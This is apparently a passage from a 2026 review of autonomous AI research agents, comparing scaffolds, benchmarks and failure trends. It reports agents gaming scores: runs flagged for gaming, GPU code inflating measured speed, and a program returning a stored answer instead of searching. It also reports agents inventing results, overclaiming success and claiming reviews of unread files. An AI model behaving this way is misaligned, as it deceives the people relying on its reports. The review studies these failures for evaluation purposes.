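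People may also be better at finding something new when they have months instead of a day. In the 936-agent study, human papers introduced a new method or concept far more often than agent studies did, although conferences had selected the human papers for novelty.

A matched test of humans and agents on open-ended research would be affordable. Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour, so six eight-hour days would cost $7,200 per person. Hiring five outside researchers for each of the two shadow-evaluation questions would cost $72,000, plus computing. The original authors could then grade the human and agent papers together without knowing which were which.

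## How much does the scaffold change?

Some of these failures may come from the scaffold, the software around the model. An agent may stop after an hour because its model has poor judgment, or because its control loop ends the run as soon as the model stops calling tools. Researchers can separate these causes by changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed. On tasks with a score, the effect has ranged from almost nothing to more than tripling the success rate. There is much less evidence for tasks without a score.

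### What each part is for

| Part of the scaffold | What it does | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Search over attempts | Keeps several candidate programs and chooses which to develop | Narrow choice of experiments |
| Outer loop | Restarts an agent that stops with time left | Early stopping |
| Separate checker | Compares the result with the code, the logs or hidden data | Overclaiming, reward hacking |
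| Enforced budget | Sets a minimum or maximum for each stage | Rushed exploration, overspending |
| Records of results | Store experiments and rules outside the conversation | Lost instructions, repeated mistakes |
| Scheduled review | Makes the agent reassess its direction at fixed times | Staying in dead ends |

The outer loop can be very simple. In *InferenceBench* (2026), where agents try to make language models run more efficiently, a short script resumes the same session whenever an agent exits before its time is up. The script ensures that the agent uses all its time, but the agent may still use it badly. The same was true of the loop that refused early stops in the land-burning project.

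Checkers are easy to build when the evidence is in a file. A program can reject a submission if the code returns a hard-coded number, if there is no saved model, or if the training log shows no drop in the loss. But checking whether an experiment answers the question takes judgment.

The parts of a scaffold can also work against each other. A rule that stops an agent from dropping a good idea after one bad result will also keep it working on a bad idea.

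### A search scaffold on 48 paper repositories

*DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) measured a large scaffold effect on 48 tasks from Papers With Code, a site that links papers to their code. In each task, the agent gets a paper, its code and data, and one GPU, and has to beat the published score. The code has not been cleaned up, although people checked beforehand that training would start.

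The simpler of the two scaffolds, adapted from METR's, follows one line of work. The other, ARG, explores several candidate solutions, keeps the promising ones, and analyses failures before trying to fix them. Each model had 24 hours per task, divided into either four runs of up to 6 hours or two of up to 12.

| Model and time limit | Success per run, simple | Success per run, ARG | Tokens per run (millions), simple and ARG | Hours used per run, simple and ARG |
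|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 6 hours | 9.4% | 33.9% | 11.2 and 10.3 | 4.2 and 2.4 |
| GPT-5, 12 hours | 15.6% | 49.0% | 13.8 and 16.1 | 6.2 and 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 6 hours | 24.5% | 30.2% | 1.1 and 9.0 | 1.2 and 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 12 hours | 22.9% | 19.8% | 1.2 and 2.9 | 1.6 and 0.8 |

With the 6-hour limit, ARG more than tripled GPT-5's success rate while using slightly fewer tokens and less time, so a larger budget can't explain the gain. For Sonnet 4, ARG used eight times as many tokens, and the success rate rose by 5.7 points. With 192 runs per scaffold, the standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points, so the increase could easily be luck, as could the small drop with the 12-hour limit. ARG also didn't prevent early stopping, since Sonnet 4's runs with the 12-hour limit ended after 0.8 hours on average.

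Success per run also differs from the share of tasks an agent can solve. When GPT-5 with ARG went from four 6-hour runs per task to two 12-hour runs, its success per run rose from 33.9 to 49.0 percent, but the number of tasks it solved at least once fell from 30 to 27. If a run had the same 33.9 percent chance on every task, four runs would solve about 81 percent of the tasks at least once. They actually solved 62.5 percent, because repeated runs tend to succeed on the same easy tasks.

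The benchmark could exaggerate the gain because it counts any improvement over the published score as a success. A lucky seed can be enough, and a scaffold that keeps the best of many variants has more chances to get one. The gains were also concentrated in a few tasks, with the five best supplying between 58 and 98 percent of the total improvement in each of the eight combinations of model, scaffold and time limit.

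Moukpe and colleagues flagged 9 to 48 percent of the simple scaffold's runs for gaming the score, and none of ARG's. They don't know why the two differ, because they never tested ARG with parts removed. They also did not measure how often their audit makes mistakes. Both models in the study date from 2025.

### A scaffold that rewrites itself

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI in which one agent redesigns another's scaffold. In the inner loop, a research agent works on scored tasks, such as training a model or improving another agent's prompts, until it has spent a fixed dollar budget on tokens and computing. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the research agent's source code and past results and proposes a rewrite. The system runs the rewritten agent on all the tasks and keeps it only if its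 average score on hidden data is the best so far.

The models stayed the same throughout: Gemini 3 Flash ran the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 ran the outer one. In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites.

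The 0.778 score is probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the result on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, including MLE-bench, FML-bench and a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the original set. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four, though an earlier version, from step 47, beat the final one on two of them.

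The rewrites addressed several of the failures in the table above:

- The original agent searched greedily. The final one chooses among five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, with a bonus for those it has rarely used. Every fifth step, it develops its best program under a different strategy.
- The original put the full history into every prompt. The final one uses a short summary, which made prompts about 7 times shorter on MLE-bench and 50 times shorter on FML-bench.
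- When at least 15 percent of its programs fail, the final agent adds recent error messages to the prompt.

Shorter prompts are cheaper, so the agent can take more steps on a fixed dollar budget. Part of the gain may therefore come from extra attempts at the same total cost, which is still an improvement for anyone paying for the runs. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which changes mattered. One of them, a penalty meant to stop the agent from choosing a result that scored high by luck, never altered its choice.

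Reward hacking also fell. In 38 test cases on GPU code, the original agent raised its measured speed without a matching benefit in real use 21 times, the final agent 12 times and the production agent 15 times. The drop from 21 to 12 is encouraging, but the three-case difference between the final and production agents could easily be due to chance.

In the shadow evaluations, Claude Fable 5 also tried to repair a scaffold, and made sweeping changes based on one example. AIDE² could propose bad rewrites safely because 92 of them were rejected for their scores. Being better at research tasks didn't make an agent measurably better at improving scaffolds. When Srikanth and colleagues put the step-47 agent in charge of the outer loop, its three runs ended at an average of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for three runs led by the production agent.

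### Why extra attempts need a score

Search helps only if there is a way to identify the best attempt. In the earlier example, 5 percent of an agent's papers are good, and an AI reviewer passes 70 percent of good papers and 30 percent of bad ones. The agent submits one paper that the reviewer passed, or any paper if none passed. The table compares this method with using a perfect test and with choosing at random.

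| Attempts | Chance that the chosen paper is good, perfect test | With the 70/30 reviewer | With a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 9% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 11% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 11% | 5% |

With the reviewer, the chance levels off at 11 percent no matter how many attempts the agent makes. On open-ended tasks, a scaffold therefore has to improve either each attempt or the way of choosing between attempts.

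### Station: a scaffold for tasks without a score

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tried to improve the attempts themselves. In their system, Station, six agents based on three companies' models choose their own research directions, run experiments, and write papers for one another. A run lasts 300 rounds, and each agent acts once per round. Du and Chung added two mechanisms:

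- *Supervisor*: one agent stops doing research and holds the others to their plans. Each of them must propose a direction and stay with it for at least 60 rounds. The supervisor rejects almost all requests to switch earlier, and it may not suggest topics.
- *Meta Reflection*: every 50 rounds, GPT-5.5 reviews an agent's work in the role of an outside human researcher. It may ask, for example, whether the agent has written off a whole class of methods after one failed run.

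Du and Chung tested Station on three questions from recent ICLR papers, with the findings withheld and web access switched off. One question was whether an AI system trained to play a box-pushing puzzle forms plans internally. Before the runs, they divided each paper's results into 10 to 12 findings. GPT-5.5 then counted how many of these each system's report contained with supporting evidence. An author of the puzzle paper checked six reports without knowing which system wrote them, and agreed with 64 of GPT-5.5's 66 verdicts.

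| System | Planning in a puzzle | Patterns in language-model outputs | Memory in neural networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | 75.8% | 70.4% | 41.9% | 62.7% |
| Station without the two mechanisms | 57.9% | not tested | not tested | |
| AI Scientist-v2 with Gemini | 18.2% | 32.4% | 11.1% | 20.6% |
| Codex with several agents | 6.1% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 15.4% |

Station's supervisor and reflection mechanisms helped on the one task where Du and Chung removed them. Without them, agents changed direction more often and were less likely to build on earlier discoveries. Du and Chung removed both at once, so the test can't show whether the supervisor or the reflection mattered. Most of Station's lead remained without either mechanism, and it still recovered more than three times as many findings as its best rival. That remaining lead could come from mixing models, letting agents work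 independently, or some other part of the system. Du and Chung don't attribute it to any one of these.

Extra compute doesn't explain Station's lead. The rival systems had at least as much experiment time. Station recovered 61.2 percent of the findings in its first 100 rounds and only 1.5 points more in the last 200. On the puzzle task, it used about as many output tokens in those first 100 rounds as Codex used in its whole run.

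The measure favours breadth because a report gets credit for every finding that matches and isn't penalised for the rest. This suits a system with six agents working in different directions. The puzzle paper's author also rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond the paper, and gave 75 percent of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. The mechanisms were tested only on that paper's question, and Chung is also a co-author of the paper. That could have influenced how the task was set up, although the rival systems received the same materials.

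Station's other two tasks had no paper to match, and each had one run and no comparison system. In one, the agents tried to stop models that read images from describing things that aren't there. They found that halving the output of certain components in the last two layers raised correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. When Du and Chung tested the change on 1,000 new examples, the same model gained only 0.8 points, though a different model gained 12.7. The idea was sound, but 40 examples were far too few to measure its effect.

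These results are the best evidence so far that a scaffold can help on open-ended questions. They show that agents can recover more of what a good paper found, but not that agents can write a paper experts would accept.

### Where the scaffold made little difference

Several comparisons found much smaller effects. The most useful one for long tasks is in *Beyond Final Scores*, which ran three models on 36 AI research and development tasks, three times each, in three scaffolds: Claude Code, the model developer's own scaffold, and the open-source OpenCode. (For Claude Opus 4.7, the first two are the same.) The tasks, time limits and machines stayed the same. Overall performance was similar across scaffolds, and the models ranked in the same order in all three.

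The scaffold mainly affected consistency. Compared with Claude Code, the developer's own scaffold raised the average over three attempts by 0.055 for Kimi K2.7 Code and 0.019 for GPT-5.5. OpenCode, which is open source, provided most of that benefit, raising the average by 0.046 and 0.014. But all of these are general coding scaffolds without a search system like ARG's, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from search.

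Developers of research scaffolds have also reported weak effects. The *ResearchGym* team suspected that its agent managed parallel experiments badly and built a version to fix this, but the change had only marginal effects. On FML-bench, a simple greedy agent tied with the AI Scientist-v2's elaborate tree search when both used the same model. In the shadow evaluations, a second scaffold with a different model produced most of the same failures, which Kirgis and colleagues take as evidence that their first scaffold was not the main cause.

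The scaffold may matter less for stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects coding scores for the same or closely related models in different scaffolds. Scores ranged from 23.2 to 38.8 percent for GPT-4o, from 33.6 to 53.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 73.2 to 77.6 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Different teams reported these figures, and a high score leaves less room for improvement, so this is weak evidence of a trend at best.

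Scaffolds with similar totals can also fail in different ways. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. Each scaffold had its own typical failures, which recurred with both models. In OpenCode, for example, idle loops used up the time limit.

*Agents Can Now Improve Other Agents* (Siegel, 2026) describes 105 runs in which researchers at Scale AI had agents rewrite other agents. It reports gains where success depended on using tools and following a workflow, but not where it depended on the model's reasoning. Most of the results above fit this pattern. ARG helped GPT-5 work through messy code, while better control loops did little for the judgment of the six-day agents. Station is the main exception, since its rules seem to have improved decisions about what to study.

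### What a fair comparison holds equal

Many comparisons of scaffolds also change something else. *Scientist World* (2026), for example, runs each model in its developer's scaffold where there is one, and states that it compares pairs of model and scaffold. Its results show users which product to choose, but they don't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

| Hold equal | Why it matters |
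|---|---|
| Model and reasoning effort | A stronger model can look like a better scaffold |
| Tokens | ARG used eight times as many as the simple scaffold with Sonnet 4 |
| GPU time | More experiments bring more discoveries and more lucky scores |
| Number of tries, and who picks the winner | Two tries at 20% succeed at least once 36% of the time |
| Prompts, web access and starting code | One scaffold may receive a hint, or find the answer online |
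| Tuning effort | Developers usually spend more time on their own scaffold |

Two scaffolds often can't be matched on both tokens and GPU time, because one may use less of the first and more of the second. AIDE² sets a single dollar budget for both, which is reasonable because each scaffold can choose how to divide it. Reporting results at several budgets would also show whether a scaffold only reaches the same result sooner. The final test should use tasks on which nobody tuned either scaffold, as Srikanth and colleagues did.

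Comparing scaffolds on open-ended tasks also requires using the same judge for every scaffold, preferably one who doesn't know which scaffold produced which paper, and setting a rule for choosing the submitted paper before anyone sees the grades. The larger obstacle is cost. Even if a better scaffold raised the chance of an acceptable paper from 5 to 20 percent, a major improvement, a test would need about 70 runs per scaffold to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. At the shadow evaluations' budget of 3,000 dollars in model credits per run, comparing two scaffolds would cost about 420,000 dollars before GPUs or expert reviewers.

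## Which failures have faded since 2024?

Models and scaffolds have improved since 2024, and agents now fail much less often at engineering. It is harder to say whether their judgment has improved, because researchers have rarely given the same open-ended task to successive generations of agents. Most tests that allow a direct comparison have a score.

### The first AI Scientist

Sakana AI announced the first version of the AI Scientist in 2024. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it independently with GPT-4o. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. The AI Scientist can't start from a prompt alone, so they also gave it a working experiment, a dataset of film ratings and two ideas.

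The system added ten ideas to an initial two and labelled all 12 as novel, although one of its own was micro-batching, a standard training technique. It reviewed the literature only through keyword searches that returned at most ten results each.

Five of the 12 experiments never ran because of coding errors, and the system often cycled through faulty versions of the same code. Some of the others ran but tested the wrong thing. One was meant to save energy by checking a model's accuracy on fewer slices of the data than usual. The system planned to compare two, three, four and five slices, but its code always used two. It also never reran the standard method, yet it reported that the new one performed better, which the experiment's design made impossible.

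The seven finished papers had a median of five references, and only 5 of the 34 references dated from 2020 or later. Four papers contained wrong or invented numbers. One claim of energy efficiency was based on a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds, while memory use rose.

With 12 experiments, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 15 to 72 percent. Beel and colleagues used one dataset and one template, and an undergraduate set up the system. A more experienced user might have had better results, but would not have changed how the system searched the literature.

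### Four research projects in 2025

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce machine learning papers with models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated and planned the ideas, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, wrote the code and the papers. Three projects failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth showed why one method for detecting attacks on a model's safety rules doesn't work. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors, accepted the resulting paper as one of 48 from 254 valid submissions.

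The AI Scientist often couldn't produce code that ran, while these agents tended to get something running that was no longer the planned experiment. One project was supposed to combine two published methods for planning inside a simulated world. The agent ran into time limits with only 1 percent of the training steps complete, and replaced the planned method with a simpler, standard one that it called "vastly more efficient". The project therefore no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra call this *implementation drift* and list it as a main cause of all three failures.

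The agents also judged results poorly. They went on to test hypotheses when the baseline was performing 95 percent below its established level, which made any comparison meaningless. In the successful project, a person had to point out that some output was degenerate. The drafts described their work as the first in its field regardless of the results.

Trehan and Chopra measured no failure rates, and they chose the four ideas with advice from researchers whose papers had inspired them. Their cases show what went wrong in 2025, but not whether the same failures had become more or less common since 2024.

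### Reproducing published work

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gave agents the code and data of published papers. At the hardest level, an agent must install the right software, run the code and correctly answer every question about the results. The best agent in 2024, GPT-4o in a purpose-built scaffold called CORE-Agent, succeeded on 21 percent of these tasks.

Scores then rose in steps that don't all measure the same thing:

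| Model | Scaffold | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | CORE-Agent | Original | 21% |
| GPT-5 | CORE-Agent, rebuilt | Original | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Code | Original | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | Original | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | Original | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | Corrected | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | Corrected | 92.3% |
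| GPT-5 | Codex | Corrected | 84.6% |

The second row comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which runs many models through the same tests. The next three come from the leaderboard's *Claude Code* page and are the cleanest comparison because only the model changes. Sonnet 4, from May 2025, solved 21 of 45 tasks, and Opus 4.5, from about half a year later, solved 35.

GPT-5's score rose from 26.7 to 84.6 percent when the scaffold and the test changed. Much of the apparent progress from 21 percent to nearly 100 therefore came from removing obstacles that had kept scores below what the models could do. A better scaffold didn't help every model, though. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that the older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent.

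That post also raised Opus 4.5's score from 78 to 95 percent by correcting grading errors and removing an impossible task. Nobody had noticed many of these errors while agents were failing most tasks. The corrected score can't be compared with the automatic scores of older models, which faulty grading may also have lowered.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then checked the test more thoroughly by reading agents' logs. They found 15 tasks with errors and 20 with shortcuts, such as an answer in a file that the agent could read without running the code. On the corrected version, which has 39 tasks, Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solved every task and several other agents missed one. Agents also did well on 19 new tasks that included physics, engineering and economics, and two of the 12 agents solved them all.

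Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 remaining failures in 390 runs. In 18, the agent reported the wrong quantity or miscalculated the right one. In 14, it ran out of time while trying one failed fix after another. In 7, it gave up, though never in Claude Code or Codex.

Implementation drift still hurt results when it happened. Runs succeeded 95 percent of the time when the agent found the cause of a problem and fixed it directly, but only 68 percent of the time when it rewrote the code from scratch. The gap was the same on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, which suggests that task difficulty doesn't explain it.

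Agents have also become useful to people reproducing less tidy papers. Five of the co-authors tried to reproduce results from 20 machine learning and social science papers, working half the time with GPT-5.4 in Codex and half without AI. Working without AI took about twice as long, and 5 of those 25 sessions reached the three-hour limit, compared with none of the 25 sessions with the agent. The agent at least partly overcame 112 of the 114 obstacles it met, while people left 11 of 60 unresolved. The study did not independently check whether the reproduced results were right, so it measures speed and persistence better than correctness.

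The agents judged their own answers poorly, even on tasks they nearly always solved. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents, running models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, how confident they were after each CORE-Bench task. Their average confidence was 32 percent, but they were right 93 percent of the time. No agent was clearly better than random guessing at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. This is the opposite of overclaiming, but an agent's caution in one setting doesn't mean it can assess its work.

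### Post-training a small model

CORE-Bench measures whether an agent can repeat an experiment, and PostTrainBench measures whether it can improve a model without starting code or a set method. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2 percent across PostTrainBench's combinations of model and task. The developers' own instruction-tuned versions of these small models reached 51.1 percent.

The scores include whatever the raw model could do before training, so the agent's improvement could be quite different from 45 percent of the developers'.

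Agents sometimes outperformed a model's developers when they could focus on one skill. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised a small Gemma model to 89 percent on a function-calling test, higher than the official version's score. The comparison favours the agent, because the developers were training a general assistant and the agent knew which test would be used.

These figures describe agents at a single point in time, so they don't show a trend. GPT-5.5's later leaderboard score isn't comparable with them because a person had to keep telling the agent to continue. Owen and Bye write that recent models do far better on AI research than models would have a year earlier. But all the models whose results they report date from 2026, so this is their judgment rather than a trend measured on InnovationEval.

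### Five complete runs in October 2026

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports the closest recent counterpart to the 2024 AI Scientist test. GPT-6.1 Sol, running in Codex, chose a research question, ran the experiments on a laptop and wrote a paper, with 12 hours to produce a draft. GPT-6 Astra criticised its shortlist of questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reran each draft's analysis and reviewed the paper, and GPT-6.1 Sol revised it.

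All five runs produced a paper without research advice from a person, and the reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in every draft. If the true failure rate were still 5 in 12, five successes in a row would happen about 7 percent of the time. The failure rate has therefore probably fallen, but the tasks also differed. The new agents worked on environmental data, not machine learning, and could choose questions that suited their laptop. The 2024 system had to modify an experiment that somebody else wrote.

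The reviewer's main objections were about what the results meant. In one study, GPT-6.1 Sol had planned a control in which it scrambled the satellite data. The scrambled data produced changes as large as the real data, which suggested that the effect wasn't real. The agent still presented the effect in the draft's abstract, breaking a rule it had written before seeing the results. It withdrew the claim after the review.

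Fujimura's agents responded better than the six-day agents did to most criticism. They adopted 29 of the 40 objections fully and 11 partly, and ran some planned analyses that they had left out. The system gave them two hours to respond and a reviewer with access to the data, so the improvement may come from the procedure as much as from newer models.

The choice of questions was still narrow. Four of the five studies used satellite data in the same processed form, and all five runs had considered that data. Two other AI models reviewed the final papers and gave them average novelty scores of 3.0 and 2.2 out of 5. These scores are weak evidence of the papers' originality because AI reviewers are unreliable judges of novelty and no human experts graded the papers.

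Agents varied in how much of their time limit they used. In a development run with minimal instructions, an earlier GPT-6 agent finished about 12 minutes into a three-hour limit. In the five final runs, GPT-6.1 Sol used 6.5 to 11.7 of its 12 hours. The longer instructions in the final runs may explain much of the difference.

### What OpenAI reports about its own work

OpenAI has better access to agents at work than any outsider, but it also chooses what to publish. In September 2026, it announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

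OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October. This rate is one of the few repeated measures of real research work. But a success that needed human help is weak evidence that the agent would have noticed its own mistake.

Other claims are harder to check. Kirgis and colleagues point out that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. The 81-page system card, where OpenAI describes the model's abilities and risks, doesn't mention this help.

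### The change in each failure

The table compares the evidence for each failure. "Unchanged" means strong agents still often show the failure and no test has found a clear decline. It doesn't mean the rate stayed constant, because tests usually differ in their tasks and definitions.

| Failure | 2024 | 2025 | Mid to late 2026 | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code doesn't run | 5 of 12 AI Scientist experiments | 3 of 4 projects failed, not all for this reason | All 5 of Fujimura's runs finished | CORE-Bench, with changes to scaffold and test | Faded |
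| Weak literature review | All 12 ideas labelled novel | No comparable rate | The six-day agents' final papers engaged only shallowly with the literature, and agents in InnovationEval oversold novelty | Different tasks | Unchanged |
| Invented results | Wrong or invented numbers in 4 of 7 papers | No comparable rate | 3% to 36% of AutoResearchEval runs, depending on the model | Different definitions | Reduced in the best models |
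| Agent replaces the planned method | One AI Scientist test used a single setting | Main cause in 3 of 4 projects | Code differs from the described method in 72% of AutoResearchEval runs | Different tasks | Unchanged |
| Narrow choice of ideas | Mostly small changes to known methods | First five programs used at most two kinds of model on 40% of tasks | Four of Fujimura's five studies used similar data | Different tasks | Unchanged |
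| Early stopping | Some MLE-bench agents quit within minutes | Often after 2 to 3 of 10 hours on PostTrainBench | 17 minutes to 5.5 hours of 12 left in Fujimura's runs | Different limits and instructions | Reduced |
| Overclaiming | A one-second gain presented as energy efficiency | Success reported despite clear failures | 78% of AutoResearchEval runs | Different tasks | Unchanged |
| Staying in dead ends | Repeated faulty versions of the same code | People ended most failed experiments | Six-day agents fixed bugs but never restarted a project | Different tasks | Faded for bugs, unchanged for whole projects |
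| Lost instructions | No comparable rate | Agents forgot settings and earlier code | First summary dropped 31% of rules on ProgramBench | No repeated test | Not measured |
| Poor judgment of results | Missed that the baseline had not been rerun | Continued with a baseline 95% too low | Unsupported conclusions in 77.5% of AutoResearchEval runs | Different tasks | Unchanged |

Of the improvements reported here, the one in early stopping is the least certain. The six-day agents also stopped early, and GPT-5.5 needed prompting to continue. Scaffolds that restart an agent can hide this failure without changing the model's tendency to stop.

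### Do harder tests hide progress?

Researchers replace a test once agents master it, so the newest failure rates usually come from tasks chosen to be difficult. None of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* met all the scientists' conditions. GPT-4o would very probably have scored zero as well, but its papers might have been far worse, and the pass rate wouldn't show the difference. Agents could therefore have improved on several of the failures judged "unchanged".

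One way around this is to compare weak and strong models on the same difficult test. In AutoResearchEval, the stronger models invented results much less often than the weaker ones, but drew unsupported conclusions about as often. Differences between weak and strong models may not match changes over time, and the judge's quota of faults may have narrowed the gap in unsupported conclusions. Still, if general progress were quickly removing unsupported conclusions, the strongest agents should have drawn noticeably fewer of them.

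Hard tests alone can't explain some failures, because they also appear on tasks that agents can easily do. The CORE-Bench agents couldn't tell their right answers from their wrong ones on a test they passed 93 percent of the time. In OverclaimBench, the proprietary models could fit every file in their context windows, but often claimed a complete review without reading them all.

Easier tests can also make progress look greater than it is. CORE-Bench includes only papers whose code was known to work and ran in under 45 minutes, and it requires agents to reproduce only selected results from each paper. Developers can adjust their scaffolds to a public test, and models may have seen its papers in training. An agent with a perfect score might therefore still fail to reproduce other published papers.

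Rerunning old tests on new models would separate these effects at little cost. Beel and colleagues published the code for their evaluation, and the AI Scientist's 12 ideas and seven papers cost 42 dollars in model fees. Running a current model in the same system would show how many of the five crashes came from GPT-4o. Giving the same film-rating problem to a current agent without the old scaffold would show whether the agent still mistakes micro-batching for a new idea.

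## Do the failures show missing general intelligence or fixable gaps?

Agents have become much better engineers since 2024, but even the strongest ones often misjudge their results and choose from a narrow range of ideas. Researchers who accept this still disagree about why. A few weeks of engineering might fix a badly designed scaffold, but if the models lack a general ability, nobody knows how long the problem will last.

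### Three explanations and what they predict

One possible explanation is that the models lack a general ability that research requires, such as judging their own work without outside feedback or seeing the limits of their own hypotheses. If so, the same weakness should appear outside research.

The training-gap explanation is that the models could learn research judgment with current methods, but developers have mostly trained them on short tasks that are easy to score.

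The unused-ability explanation is that the models can already do what research requires, but a broken tool, a missing instruction or a missing checker in the scaffold holds them back. Kirgis and colleagues call this *scaffold overhang*.

| Change | Missing ability | Training gap | Unused ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better scaffold, same model | Fewer slips, same poor judgment | Some bad habits go, others remain | Large gain, including in judgment |
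| Better model, same scaffold | Judgment improves in many fields at once | Judgment improves only if training included research-like work | Little gain |
| Task comes with a score | Large gain, because the score replaces judgment | Large gain, because the task resembles training | Large gain, because the score does the scaffold's checking |
| Agent receives the answer | Large gain if only ideas were missing | Gain on short tasks, less on long ones | Gain only if the scaffold also makes the agent check its work |

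Giving agents a score can't distinguish between the three explanations, because all of them predict that agents will do much better with one. Fei and colleagues add that agents still take shortcuts when they have a score, but in a different form. In one of their tasks, on quantum error correction, the agent had to search for the best arrangement of certain operations. It wrote a program that could do the search, but by default the program returned an answer stored in advance. It ran the search only if someone turned on a setting that the grader never used.

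Giving agents the answer is a better test. In InnovationEval, Claude Fable 5 fell short of the human method even when given the text of the paper describing it, so a shortage of ideas can't be the whole problem. The missing ability could still be judgment, which an agent needs to decide whether a disappointing run reflects a bad method or a bug.

The evidence from changing the scaffold is mixed. Station recovered more of a paper's findings with its supervisor and outside reviewer than without them, which suggests the agents had ability they weren't using. But the loop that kept GPT-5.6 Sol working on the tabular question did not lead to a good paper. A scaffold may help most when someone can write the right behaviour as a rule, such as staying with one direction for 60 rounds. It is much harder to write a rule for recognising that a result is uninteresting.

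Stronger models in AutoResearchEval drew unsupported conclusions about as often as weaker ones. This counts against the idea that judgment will develop simply because models become more capable, but it doesn't show whether the right training would produce it.

### The disagreement among the shadow-evaluation authors

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that their agents mainly lacked creativity and judgment, and that the scaffold was probably not the main cause of the failures. The twelve forecasters were less sure about the scaffold beforehand. When asked whether a stronger scaffold for current models could have prevented a failure, three said yes, eight said maybe and one said no.

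The co-authors did not agree on how to describe the failure, even after seeing the results. Their suggestions included a lack of creativity, epistemic lock-in, short-sightedness and functional fixedness, which means seeing only the usual use of a familiar thing. The paper uses "creative problem solving" because this describes what the task required, while most of the other terms describe a mechanism inside the agent.

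The cause matters because the remedies differ. If an agent is locked in to its earlier ideas, a new subagent that knows nothing of the failed attempts should come up with better ones. If the model lacks creativity, the new subagent will probably suggest the same ideas again. The six-day agents rarely tried this, so we can't tell from their logs which explanation is right. Forcing a fresh start after the tabular agent's sixth approach failed would have been an easy way to test this.

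The best argument for a missing general ability is that similar weaknesses appear in tasks unrelated to research. Kirgis and colleagues point to SimpleBench, a set of trick questions that models had not mastered by July 2026, although they had mastered much more technical tests. They suspect a shared weakness, a failure to question the premise of a request. They also cite an experiment by Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game, kept notes on what they had learned, and were no better after 30 attempts.

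Someone who blames a training gap could answer that developers rarely train models to improve at a game from their own notes either. If enough separate skills are untrained, the result looks the same from outside as a missing general ability. Training a model on long research projects in one field and testing its judgment in another could distinguish the two explanations. Broad improvement would favour the training gap, while improvement only in the trained field would support a missing general ability.

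### How much an outside check could repair

Fei and colleagues think the model itself lacks a metacognitive loop, but that outside checks could catch many of the failures. They doubt that stronger models alone will eliminate unsupported claims, because the agents already have what they need to catch such claims.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much is repairable:

- Unsupported claims are two thirds of the grounding failures, which are 31.0 percent of all hits. That makes about 21 percent of the total.
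- Failures to judge results, such as finding a flaw and leaving it in place, are 62 percent of a group that accounts for 27.6 percent of all hits. That makes about 17 percent.
- Failures to recognise limits, such as never considering a second hypothesis, are 27 percent of the same group, or about 7 percent of all hits.

In principle, a scaffold that refuses faulty reports could address the 38 percent in the first two items. It couldn't address the 7 percent, which is probably an undercount, because a missing hypothesis leaves no trace. Another third of all hits involve shortcuts, overclaiming and other integrity faults. Fei and colleagues say these call for a check, outside the agent's control, on whether the method supports the conclusion. Such a check takes scientific judgment, so another language model performing it may have the same weakness as the agent.

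The estimate also depends on how the experts divided the failures into patterns. But it suggests that better scaffolds could help even if the failures originate in the model, because a scaffold could enforce a habit that the model lacks. Researchers quoted in an August 2026 *Nature* report likewise blame weak guardrails in the scaffold.

### Those who expect the gap to close

The most detailed support for the training-gap explanation comes from work on false claims of success. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, suspects that training rewarded work that merely looked successful, and Smyth and colleagues suggest that the training tasks were too short to teach agents to finish their work. Both accounts explain why agents stop early or oversell their results better than they explain why agents' ideas are unoriginal.

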